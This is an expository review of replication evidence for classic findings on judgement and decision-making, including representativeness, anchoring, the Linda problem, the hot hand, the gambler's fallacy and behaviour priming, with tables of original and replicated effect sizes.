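Representativeness is Kahneman and Tversky's term for judging probability by resemblance, as people do when they guess that shy, tidy Steve is a librarian. In a 1972 paper they argued that it leads people to ignore statistical facts such as sample size. In the paper's best-known problem, a town has two hospitals, one delivering about 45 babies a day and the other about 15. For a year, each hospital counts the days on which more than 60% of the babies are boys. People most often say the two hospitals will count about the same number of these days. The smaller hospital should count about 55 and the larger about 25, because the share of boys varies more in small samples.

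Tversky and Kahneman (1973) explain that people judge a sequence more probable when it matches the expected proportions and looks random. In six tosses of a fair coin, heads-tails-heads-tails-tails-heads seems more likely than three heads followed by three tails, although each has a probability of one in 64.

Nobody directly replicated the 1972 paper for half a century, which weakens the claim that researchers checked the classics long ago. Gilad Feldman, a psychologist who ran a large replication programme at the University of Hong Kong, eventually did so with his team. They registered their plan, put nine of the paper's problems to 623 people online, and replicated eight. This is strong evidence that the answers are typical. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues report that the team also found support for the disputed Linda problem with 1,032 people.

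The team's work on two related papers is at an earlier stage. One is the 1971 survey in which psychologists put too much trust in small samples. Syed calls that article "shockingly sparse" on its method, sample and findings, so a close repeat is impossible. The plan he approved in 2023 gives ordinary people reworded versions of the problems, with varying sample sizes. It can test whether people in general share the error, but not whether trained researchers still make it.

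A reviewer of that plan noticed that the problem about children's IQ scores requires a correction of only one point, and suggested trying smaller samples. With ten children instead of 50, the right answer would be 105, and the mistake would be easier to detect.

Kahneman and Tversky (1972) first circulated the other paper, on prediction, as a research bulletin, and published it in a journal the following year. They found that people rank possible outcomes by likelihood in the same order as they rank them by resemblance, with little regard for how common each outcome is, and that their numerical forecasts are too extreme. Suppose a test correlates 0.3 with later grades. A candidate who scores two standard deviations above average should expect grades only 0.6 standard deviations above average, but people who see an outstanding score intuitively forecast outstanding grades.

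These studies matter more to the book than the 1972 problems do, because chapter 14 is built around one of them. Participants read a sketch of a graduate student called Tom W and guessed his field from the stereotype he fitted, neglecting how many students each field had. In *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, Chan and Feldman (2024) plan to repeat all seven studies from the original paper with 1,309 people. The results in their manuscript are placeholders made from random data, so they aren't evidence for or against the original findings.

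### Availability, hindsight and overconfidence

Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It is one of Kahneman and Tversky's most famous ideas, yet neither Many Labs project repeated its standard demonstrations. In one of these, people judge whether a letter such as K appears more often in first or third place in English words. Tversky and Kahneman used five consonants that are all more common in third place, although most English consonants are more common in first. In 1998 Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters and found that availability did not predict people's estimates. The letter task is therefore weak evidence for availability, though the principle may well be true of other judgements.

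Kahneman's chapter on availability relies on an experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues. They asked some people to recall six occasions on which they had behaved assertively and others to recall twelve. The people who listed twelve had more evidence of being assertive but rated themselves as less so, apparently because the last few examples were hard to recall. The experiment is ingenious because it separates the number of examples from the ease of recalling them.

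*Many Labs 2* did test a related idea, that what one question brings to mind affects the answer to the next. In 1991 Schwarz, Fritz Strack and Hans-Peter Mai asked people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life overall. The two answers correlated at 0.67 when the relationship question came first and at 0.32 when it came second. In the replication the figures were 0.38 and 0.44, a small difference in the opposite direction. Earlier tasks might have interfered, so Klein and colleagues also looked at the 470 people who answered these questions before any other task. The correlation was 0.41 in both orders.

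That failure makes one of the book's own examples look unreliable. To illustrate substitution, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one, Kahneman describes a very similar experiment that asked German students about their happiness and their recent dates. The general idea of substitution has other support, including the bat-and-ball puzzle.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it had been likely all along. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who were told an outcome rated it as more probable than readers who were not, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Feldman's team repeated the experiment and found the bias again, so the finding is probably secure.

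Overconfidence is harder to assess because the word covers three different errors, which Don Moore and Paul Healy separated in 2008. Consider a student who has just taken an exam:

- *Overestimation* is thinking she scored 80 when she scored 65.
- *Overplacement* is thinking she beat most of the class when she came in the middle.
- *Overprecision* is being 90% sure that her score lies between 78 and 82, when ranges she feels that sure about contain the right answer only half the time.

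On a hard test, people tend to overestimate their own score but also to think that others did better. On an easy test, they tend to underestimate their score but think they beat the others. So it isn't true in general that people overrate themselves, and the claim in chapter 24 that most people consider themselves above average applies mainly to things they find easy.

Overprecision is the most consistent of the three. Kahneman reports a survey in which chief financial officers forecast stock market returns and gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the result. The returns should have fallen outside those ranges one time in five, but did so about two times in three.

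### Findings that failed

Ten of the items in *Many Labs 2* test judgements of quantity, value, likelihood or similarity of the kind that Kahneman and Tversky studied. Five are the successes above, counting each false consensus story separately. The other five failed, including the item on life satisfaction. The remaining four failures had results close to zero or in the wrong direction.

The most informative failure involved incidental anchors, which are numbers that just happen to be nearby when people make an estimate. Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich told people about a new mobile phone and asked what share of its sales would come from the United States. People guessed 58% if the phone was called the P97 and 52% if it was called the P17. In the replication, people guessed 50% and 49% for their own region. The researchers had worried that the number keys on a keyboard might interfere,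 so 11 sites used pencil and paper, but the effect was absent there too. A number seems to have little or no influence on an estimate unless people consider it when they make the estimate.

A finding about emotion and risk also failed to replicate. Yuval Rottenstreich and Hsee asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, and when there was only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. Kahneman cites this work in his chapter on rare events to support the idea that emotional outcomes make people less sensitive to probability. A replication with 7,218 people found a small effect in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely.

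Eldar Shafir asked people to decide a custody case between an average parent and one with striking virtues and striking faults. People were more likely to award custody to the striking parent and also more likely to deny it, and the two percentages added up to 119%. Shafir argued that people look for virtues when they choose and faults when they reject. In the replication, the two figures added up to 93%. Feldman's team later repeated all eight problems in Shafir's paper, and only two replicated.

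The remaining failure is a finding that Tversky and Itamar Gati reported in 1978, that the order of a comparison affects how similar two things seem. For example, Mexico seemed more like the United States than the United States seemed like Mexico. The original effect size was 0.48, but it was 0.01 in the replication, which had 3,549 participants.

The judgement items therefore did no better than the rest of the project, while some classic social psychology findings replicated very well. In one study, participants read an essay for or against the death penalty and learned that the writer had been assigned that side. They still inferred that the writer believed it, and the effect size was 1.82, one of the largest in the project. A reader who trusted judgement research and distrusted social psychology would have been wrong about this study and about all five of the failures.

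Feldman's programme has produced similar results on a larger scale. It has completed more than 120 direct replications with the help of over 400 students. *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making* (Feldman, 2019) gave an early count of 23 successes, 3 partial successes, 6 inconclusive results and 7 likely failures. That is a success rate of 59%, or 67% if partial successes are included.

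*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later batch from the same programme. Feldman had chosen well-known studies in social psychology and decision research, with a median of 1,039 citations. Sixteen of the 28 (57%) gave a significant result in the original direction. Adding the 39 finished replications in the earlier count, which are presumably different ones, gives a combined total of 39 clear successes out of 67 (58%). That is somewhat higher than the 49% that SCORE found for psychology papers, but far below the near-perfect record that the anchoring results might suggest.

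Before the results were known, researchers bet on each replication in a market, where the price of a contract served as the estimated probability of success. The average price implied that 70% of the 28 studies would replicate, but only 16 did. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the market was right about 18 studies, two more than someone who had predicted success every time. Many years after Tversky and Kahneman's survey, researchers may still expect too much of published findings, although 28 studies are too few to be sure.

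One reason to treat the 57% with care is that it combines two fields, so it doesn't measure how decision research did by itself. Eight of the verdicts also depended on several tests at once, and for some studies the full replication report reached a different overall conclusion. The replications were planned to have at least 95% power, but only for effects of the original size, so some of the 12 failures may reflect real but smaller effects, like the belief about tempting fate.

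The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to help one particular person than to help an anonymous person or a group. Its failure to replicate matters in practice because charities have built appeals around it. In a 2005 experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, people offered more to a single sick child when they learned the child's name and age and saw a picture. Majumder and colleagues found no such effect when they repeated the experiment in 2024, in a study listed in FORRT's *Judgment and Decision Making*, an online catalogue of replications. Individual stories may still move donors in some settings.

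### Direct tests against the R-Index

The direct evidence for anchoring is far better than chapter 11's failing R-Index grade suggests. An experiment on an effect larger than one standard deviation has high power even with a few dozen people, so the weak results in chapter 11 probably come from its more unusual examples. These include German judges who rolled loaded dice before proposing a prison sentence, and museum visitors who considered donating to save seabirds. The low grade is a good reason not to take the size of such effects literally, but it isn't evidence against anchoring itself.

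The failing grades for chapters 14 and 16, on base rates, are harder to check, and they rest on so few results that they carry little weight. But the successful replication of the 1972 paper doesn't overturn them, because it mainly concerned sample size and what people think randomness looks like, while these chapters are about ignoring how common something is. People who neglect sample size may still take base rates into account. Direct repeats of the 1973 studies would settle the matter. Until then, it is reasonable to believe the effect exists without being very confident about its size.

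Schimmack's distrust of results that only just reach significance is better supported than the chapter grades. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite pooled data from earlier forecasting projects, in which 74% of findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those with a higher p-value.

The ten judgement items in *Many Labs 2* follow the same pattern. Of the five with an original p-value below 0.005, both false consensus stories, the scarf and coat, and the $5 saving replicated, while Tversky and Gati's finding did not. Of the five with weaker p-values, only the belief about tempting fate replicated, with an effect half the original size. Ten items are a small sample, but they suggest that the strength of the original evidence is a better guide to whether a finding will replicate than its field is.

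The view that the research on judgement stands is therefore well supported for particular findings but weakly supported as a general rule. In the table, effect sizes are in d unless otherwise stated, and a minus sign means that the replication found an effect in the opposite direction to the original.

| Finding | Original result | Best replication | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on a number given with the question | 0.93 | Klein and colleagues, 2014: 1.17 to 2.42 | Holds, very large |
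| Anchoring on an incidental number | 0.30 | Klein and colleagues, 2018: 0.04 | Failed |
| Gambler's fallacy, looking back | 0.69 | Klein and colleagues, 2014: 0.61 | Holds |
| Sunk cost | 0.23 | Klein and colleagues, 2014: 0.27 | Holds, small |
| Representativeness, 1972 problems | People ignored sample size and other statistical facts | Feldman's team: 8 of 9 problems, 623 people | Mostly holds |
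| Trust in small samples (1971) and prediction by resemblance (1973) | Psychologists overrated small samples; forecasts followed resemblance | Registered plans of 2023 and 2024 | Not settled |
| Availability, letter positions | People overrated the first position | Sedlmeier and colleagues, 1998: not supported with more letters | Doubtful |
| Effect of question order on life satisfaction | Correlations of 0.67 and 0.32 | Klein and colleagues, 2018: 0.38 and 0.44 | Failed |
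| Hindsight bias | Known outcomes seemed more probable | Feldman's team: same direction | Holds |
| Overconfidence | Ranges too narrow; self-ratings too high | No single decisive test | Overprecision well supported, the rest depends on the task |
| False consensus | 0.99 and 0.80 | Klein and colleagues, 2018: 1.18 and 0.95 | Holds, large |
| Less-is-better | 0.69 | Klein and colleagues, 2018: 0.78 | Holds |
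| Travelling to save $5 | 1.08 | Klein and colleagues, 2018: 0.40 | Holds, much smaller |
| Tempting fate | 0.39 | Klein and colleagues, 2018: 0.18 | Holds, half the size |
| Emotion and insensitivity to probability | 0.74 | Klein and colleagues, 2018: −0.08 | Failed |
| Choosing versus rejecting | 0.35 | Klein and colleagues, 2018: −0.13 | Failed |
| Order of comparison and similarity | 0.48 | Klein and colleagues, 2018: 0.01 | Failed |
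| Identifiable victim effect | More help for one identified child | Majumder and colleagues, 2024: no effect | Failed |

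## The view that the effects are real but often not errors

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig accept that most people answer Kahneman and Tversky's problems much as the two men reported, but they dispute that the answers are mistakes. An experimenter who calls an answer wrong assumes that the answer she compares it with is correct, that participants understood the question as she meant it, and that the task resembles the situations in which people normally use the skill being tested. A replication relies on the same assumptions, so it can't test them.

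Gigerenzer and Hertwig judge thinking by its ecological rationality, meaning that a mental shortcut is rational to the extent that it works well in the environment where people use it, even if it breaks a rule of logic or probability. For example, a fielder under a high ball watches the angle at which she sees it and keeps adjusting her run, without calculating where the ball will land. If an experimenter stopped her halfway and asked her to mark the landing spot, she might do badly, but that would be weak evidence of how well she catches.

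The idea owes much to Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who argued in the 1940s and 1950s that experimenters should sample their problems from ordinary life as carefully as they sample their participants. The letter task breaks this rule because its five consonants are unusual. Someone who always guesses that a consonant is more common in first position would be right about most consonants but wrong about all five in the experiment.

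### Experiments without learning

Psychologists once rated people's statistical reasoning more highly. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments and concluded that probability theory gives a good first approximation to how people draw inferences. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman rejected that conclusion in *Science*, and most of the field followed them. *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021) traces much of the reversal to a change in how psychologists ran their experiments.

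Ward Edwards, who founded the older line of research, told people about two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue. A coin toss decided which bag was used. Participants saw 12 chips, one at a time, and after each chip they estimated the probability that the bag was the mostly red one. After the twelfth chip they learned which bag it was and began again with new bags. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. After eight red chips and four blue ones, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. People moved their estimates in the right direction but not far enough.

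Kahneman and Tversky condensed a problem of this kind into a paragraph and asked for a single answer. Bayes's theorem is the rule for revising a probability from evidence. Edwards thought people followed it too cautiously, while Kahneman and Tversky concluded that man "is not Bayesian at all".

Lejarraga and Hertwig checked whether the two tasks were typical by comparing the experiments in the 1967 review with the 30 in Kahneman and Tversky's four founding papers.

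| Feature of the experiments | Reviewed in 1967 | Kahneman and Tversky, 1971–1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave participants feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Included practice | 40% | 7% |
| Used real objects, such as chips or dice | 66% | 3% |
| Median number of answers per person | 77.5 | 3 |
| Offered payment or another reward | 37% | 33% |

Rewards were about equally common in both groups' experiments, so they can't explain why the researchers reached opposite conclusions. The written format then became the norm. Lejarraga and Hertwig, who coded 604 experiments in all, found that later researchers on base rates, anchoring and two other classic topics rarely gave participants practice or feedback either. The word "learning" doesn't appear in the index of Kahneman's book.

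To show that a difference in method caused a difference in results, researchers have to vary the method and keep the problem the same. Schulze and Hertwig did this with problems that call for Bayes's theorem. Adults who read the statistics gave the correct probability in 18% of their answers, compared with 79% for adults who learned them from experience. Armstrong and Spaniol gave 160 people information about medical screening tests, either in a written passage or in a slideshow of patients. The readers' errors were about five times as large as the viewers'.

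This is good evidence that people reason better about cases they have watched than about statistics they have read, but it has limits, which Lejarraga and Hertwig acknowledge. Hindsight bias persists however much experience people have. People who learn from a small sample may never see a rare event, and then they tend to give it too little weight. People also have to make many real decisions from descriptions. A patient reads one leaflet about one test, without first seeing the results of a hundred earlier patients. If she misjudges her result, she has still made an error, but it is a poor guide to how she would judge something she has dealt with for years.

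### A test result in two formats

Gigerenzer's best-known remedy is to keep the written problem but express its numbers differently. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 80% of those who have it but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of those who don't. What is the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease?

Solving the problem in percentages takes several steps. People who have the disease and test positive make up 1% × 80% = 0.8% of everyone. People who don't have it but test positive make up 99% × 9.6% = 9.5% of everyone. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is therefore 0.8 / (0.8 + 9.5), or about 8%. A reader who remembers only that the test detects 80% of cases will guess far too high.

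Natural frequencies are counts like those a doctor would get by tallying patients as they came in. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage used this problem in 1995, and *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reprints their counts for 1,000 people. Ten have the disease, and eight of them test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, 95 test positive. So eight of the 103 people who test positive are ill, which is again about 8%.

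The second version is easier because the counts already contain the base rate. A reader can forget that ten people in 1,000 are ill and still get the right answer from the eight and the 95. This works only when both counts come from the same 1,000 people. If the counts were instead "80 in every 100 patients" and "96 in every 1,000 healthy people", the reader would still need the base rate to get the answer.

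McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, set out to reconcile twenty years of research on natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report that in the finished meta-analysis, 4% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems when given probabilities and 24% did when given natural frequencies. That sixfold gain still leaves about three-quarters of people with the wrong answer. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found the same kind of gain among 342 college students, but mainly among those who were already good with numbers.

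Psychologists disagree about why the format helps, and *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, by Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, describes the two main explanations. The ecological account is that evolution shaped the mind to handle counts of events easily and automatically. The nested-sets account is that the format shows that the eight ill people belong to the group of 103, and people then have to reason out the answer. Chapman and Liu's result fits the nested-sets account better, since an automatic skill shouldn't depend so much on numeracy.

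The right answer is 8% in both formats. A doctor who reads the percentages and tells a patient that she is probably ill has made an error, and the patient may have an unnecessary operation because of it. Gigerenzer has shown that such errors are partly due to how people present the numbers, and that they are easy to reduce. That counts against the idea that the mind has no grasp of base rates, but they are still errors.

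### Linda the bank teller

The longest dispute concerns a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in the early 1980s. It describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked statements about her by probability. Most people ranked the statement that she is a bank teller and an active feminist above the statement that she is a bank teller.

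Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first. Tversky and Kahneman called the error the conjunction fallacy. In 1983 they explained it by representativeness, saying that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. They got the same pattern when separate groups judged the two statements.

Critics proposed that participants were sensibly answering a different question.

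- "Probable" can mean something like "plausible" in everyday speech, and the longer statement does make a more plausible story.
- Next to the longer statement, "Linda is a bank teller" may seem to imply that she isn't a feminist.
- "And" can join two groups instead of narrowing one. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party doesn't mean only those colleagues who are also friends.

Gigerenzer also objected to the standard itself, arguing that if a probability is a frequency in a long series, the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller has no correct value. The two descriptions can still be ranked, because a bet on "feminist bank teller" can win only if a bet on "bank teller" also wins. Anyone who prefers the first bet at the same price is therefore making a mistake, whatever probability means.

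Asking for counts removes the word "probable" from the question. Hertwig and Gigerenzer told people about 200 women who fitted Linda's description and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were bank tellers active in the feminist movement. When the same people answered both questions, the fallacy disappeared. Tversky and Kahneman had seen a similar drop in 1983 with a question about health and age.

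In their 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, Kahneman and Tversky reported giving the count version to three groups of students. Most of the students who estimated both categories obeyed the rule. The other two groups estimated one category each, and the average was higher for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for bank tellers. These two groups never saw the word "probable", and they couldn't misread the shorter statement by comparing it with the longer one, so only the objection about "and" remained.

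Hertwig then tested how students in Munich interpreted "and". On average, they estimated that out of 1,000 women like Linda, 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". When Hertwig replaced "and" with "who are", the average for the combined category fell to 125 and the effect disappeared. Nearly a third of those who judged the "and" version had asked the experimenter which meaning of "and" he intended.

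Hertwig and Kahneman ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in what the three called an adversarial collaboration (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*). Hertwig predicted that the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which can't easily mean two separate groups, would remove the conjunction effect, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. They also used a second character, James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, and asked how many people like him were Republicans, artists or both.

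Kahneman was right in the first experiment, at least about Linda. Participants in that experiment also estimated an unrelated category, high school teachers. Hertwig proposed dropping this extra item, and in the second experiment his phrase removed the effect, which Kahneman called "a complete surprise". Kahneman then proposed adding five extra items and asking people to rank all the items first, and the effect returned. The two agreed that extra items encourage people to compare categories and that comparison makes the fallacy more likely, but they still disagreed about why.

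Two decades later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people and no extra items. The table gives the average estimate out of 100 people like Linda or James.

| Category | 2001, one extra item | 2001, none | 2001, five | 2021, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
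| Linda: bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Linda: bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| James: Republicans and artists | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| James: Republicans and are artists | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 15.6 |

For Linda, both phrases roughly doubled the estimate, with an effect size of about 0.5, and the choice of phrase made no difference. The replication repeated the 2001 experiment that had favoured Hertwig, so his best evidence did not hold up. Kahneman's explanation of that experiment, that people reason more carefully when they judge a single item, did not hold up either.

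The fallacy did not appear for James, and estimates for the combined category were slightly lower than for Republicans. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the two descriptions differ in strength. Participants thought that 58 in 100 people like Linda were feminists and only 10 were bank tellers, while the figures for James were 36 artists and 18 Republicans. Earlier researchers had found that the fallacy is most likely when one part of the combination seems very likely and the other very unlikely. That fits Kahneman's account, but it also means that the famous Linda result depends a good deal on the choice of character.

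Hertwig also objects that when separate groups judge the two categories, no individual contradicts himself, and the replication doesn't answer this. Such comparisons can produce absurd results. Michael Birnbaum found that one group rated the number 9 as larger than another group rated 221. The objection is weaker here because "how many out of 100" means the same thing to both groups, whereas the meaning of "large" depends on what each group has in mind. Still, the fair conclusion is that a vivid detail raises people's estimates when they have nothing simpler to compare it with, since most people who see both categories as counts get the order right.

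### The hot hand

In research on the hot hand, the researchers' own standard was wrong. Basketball players and fans believe in the hot hand, meaning that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. In 1985 Tversky, Thomas Gilovich and Robert Vallone had 26 college players take up to 100 shots each. On average they made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses, a difference that chance could easily produce. Kahneman's book calls the belief in the hot hand "a massive and widespread cognitive illusion".

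The researchers had assumed that a player with constant ability would score equally well after hits and after misses. *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) proved that this is false for the averages the researchers calculated. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times, records each flip that immediately follows a head, and works out the share of heads among those flips. The three flips can produce eight equally likely sequences.

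| Sequence | Flips straight after a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Six sequences have a share, and the average of those shares is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) ÷ 6 = 5/12, or about 42%, although the coin is fair and the flips are independent. Exactly half of the eight flips in the middle column are heads. The average falls below half because it gives each sequence the same weight, so the two heads in HHH count for no more than the single tail in HTH.

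The 1985 analysis averaged across players in the same way. A player with no hot hand who makes half of 100 shots should appear, on average, to shoot about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The real players shot an average of 3 points better after three hits. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figures, that advantage rose to 13 points, about the gap between a typical three-point shooter in the NBA and the best one.

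Two later teams had replicated the 1985 finding, and their results had looked like independent support for it, but both teams used the same biased measure. In one replication, with only 40 shots per player, the expected bias was 20 points, and correcting it changed the difference from −2 to +18.

The corrected data are less conclusive than they first seem. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) found clear evidence of streaks for only one of the 26 players, who made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 out of 18. They calculate that the available shooting experiments are too small to measure a realistic hot hand. *The Hot Hand in Actual Game Situations* (2020) reports a negative average effect across 153 players in real games, though some individuals were streaky. Fans may therefore believe in a stronger hot hand than exists, as Miller and Sanjurjo concede.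 But nobody has measured the belief and the streaks on the same scale, so the claim that the belief is a massive illusion is unproven.

### Guessing the next ball

The gambler's fallacy is the expectation that a streak will end. Many Labs found it when people guessed how long a man had been rolling dice, but evidence for it in predictions depends on how experimenters ask for them. In *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025) showed 750 people random sequences of coloured balls. Those who had to name the next colour tended to predict a change, while those who gave a probability showed no significant fallacy. When two colours are equally likely, neither is a worse guess, so a person can know that the chances are even and still say "blue" after three reds because she has to name a colour.

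Two re-analyses of the same data have weakened that result. van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the original figures and agreed that the two kinds of prediction differ. But they also found strong evidence of the fallacy in the probability judgments, where it grew as streaks got longer. *A Gambler’s Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random* reaches the same conclusion using a different analysis. An independent study, *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* (2023), had already found the bias in both kinds of prediction for a 50–50 device, with a larger bias in either-or guesses. Together, these studies suggest that the fallacy is real and that either-or guesses exaggerate it.

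Dorst (2024), in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, argues that perfectly rational people who don't know how a sequence arises would also commit the fallacy. As they watch a random process, they can rule out a tendency for outcomes to repeat before they can rule out a tendency for outcomes to alternate, so for a while most of them lean towards expecting a switch. Miller and Sanjurjo's arithmetic suggests another way to form this expectation without being irrational. In short sequences of coin flips, the proportion of heads among flips that follow a head averages less than half, so someone who remembers these proportions from many sequences would have evidence for switching. Both arguments justify the expectation in someone who is unsure of the process, but less so in a gambler who knows that the dice are fair.

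### Which errors survive a change of format

Kahneman and Tversky's general answer in 1996 was that counts don't stop people from using shortcuts but make the correct rule easier to notice, especially when people see both options. An experimenter who wants to observe an intuition should therefore show each person only one option. Collins adds in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that Gigerenzer's critique concerns only two of the 12 biases in Kahneman and Tversky's 1974 article.

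Later evidence mostly supports this reply's defence of the effects, and supports Gigerenzer on how much they reveal about human ability. The conjunction fallacy persists when questions use counts instead of probabilities, if people judge one description at a time. Planners usually see a detailed scenario on its own, so comparing it with a less detailed version is an easy precaution. Base-rate neglect shrinks with natural frequencies, and much more with direct experience, but it remains a serious error for people who have only the percentages.

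The argument about formats mostly does not apply to anchoring. The Many Labs questions were about a height, a distance and two counts, so there was no probability to restate, although participants may have taken the number they saw as a hint. Experience, the critics' most effective remedy, does not eliminate hindsight bias. Of the biases examined here, only the hot hand has lost its standing as a demonstrated error, and it did so because two economists scrutinized the standard it was judged by, not because of a new format or a failed replication.

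## Whether incidental cues change behaviour

The dispute over the priming chapter is about whether the effects exist at all, whereas critics such as Gigerenzer accept that Kahneman and Tversky's effects exist and argue about what they mean. Kahneman describes about a dozen priming experiments in which something people hardly noticed, such as a word, a poster or the position of their own lips, changed what they felt or did. His remark that "disbelief is not an option" applied to all of them, and he added that readers "have no choice but to accept" the main conclusions.

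### From related words to actions

The chapter starts from semantic priming, in which one word makes related words easier to recognise or recall. In a standard experiment, people see strings of letters and quickly decide whether each is a word. They recognise "nurse" sooner after "doctor" than after "airplane". *On the psychology of environmental preferences* uses this example to explain the theory that memory works like a web of concepts, in which activating one concept partly activates those linked to it.

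Semantic priming is well established. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists an earlier meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.80 across 88 results. The effect is brief, often fading within seconds.

Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, explain that supporters of behaviour priming propose a link from perception to behaviour, in which words about old age bring slowness to mind and the idea of slowness then makes people walk more slowly. Evidence that words bring related ideas to mind is not evidence that those ideas change behaviour.

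### Old-age words and walking speed

Bargh, Chen and Burrows published the chapter's most famous experiment in 1996. Thirty students at New York University each made four-word sentences from 30 sets of five words. One group's sets included words associated with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle", but none about slowness. As each student left, a confederate in the corridor used a hidden stopwatch to time the first 9.75 metres of the walk to the lift. Students who had seen the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. A repeat with 30 new students gave averages of 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. The effect sizes were 1.04 and 0.79, which are very large for such a slight cue.

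Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels, timing them with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Students who saw old-age words took 6.27 seconds to walk down the hallway and the others took 6.39, so the old-age group was slightly faster, not slower as in the original. A study of this size would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the original, but it had only about a 63% chance of detecting one of 0.42 standard deviations, so the words might still slow people by a smaller amount.

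The Brussels team then tested whether experimenters could produce the effect themselves. Ten new experimenters each tested five students. The researchers led half the experimenters to expect old-age words to make people walk more slowly, and the other half to expect the opposite. They also made it obvious to them which students had seen the old-age words. Each experimenter timed the students' walks with a stopwatch while the sensors ran. The table gives the average times in seconds.

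| Experimenter expected | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 | 6.52 |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 | 6.01 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 |

In the sensor timings, the old-age words slowed students only when the experimenter expected them to walk more slowly. The stopwatch times were also biased towards the experimenter's expectations, and even showed students speeding up when the sensors did not.

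Expectations can therefore produce a result like Bargh's, but that doesn't prove they did so in 1996. The original article reported a precaution to keep the experimenter from knowing each student's condition, although Doyen and colleagues wrote that it reported none. He packed the word tasks in advance and picked packets at random. He could still have glimpsed the words, which the Brussels team found easy to do by accident, but nobody has shown that he did. The second Brussels experiment had only about a dozen students behind each average, so its results deserve the same caution as Bargh's.

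Bargh answered in a blog post that he later took down. Replicability-Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) goes through his objections, most of which are weak. He argued that the Belgian team had used too many old-age words, one in each of the 30 items, so students might have noticed the theme. But his own article lists 28 such words for 30 items. He also suggested that Belgians might not associate old age with slowness. The Belgian team had asked 80 people which words they associated with old age, whereas Bargh's team had never checked whether its own students made the connection.

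Other researchers had failed to reproduce the slowing effect before Doyen did. In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues compared old-age words with neutral ones in two experiments and found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29, neither significant. Their article focused on students who also judged a particular old person, the Dutch Queen Mother. These students walked faster, and the researchers presented this as a discovery about when priming reverses. Other teams reported that old-age words slowed only certain people, such as the highly self-conscious. Each article looked like support for priming, although none of the teams had reproduced the simple difference between old-age and neutral words.

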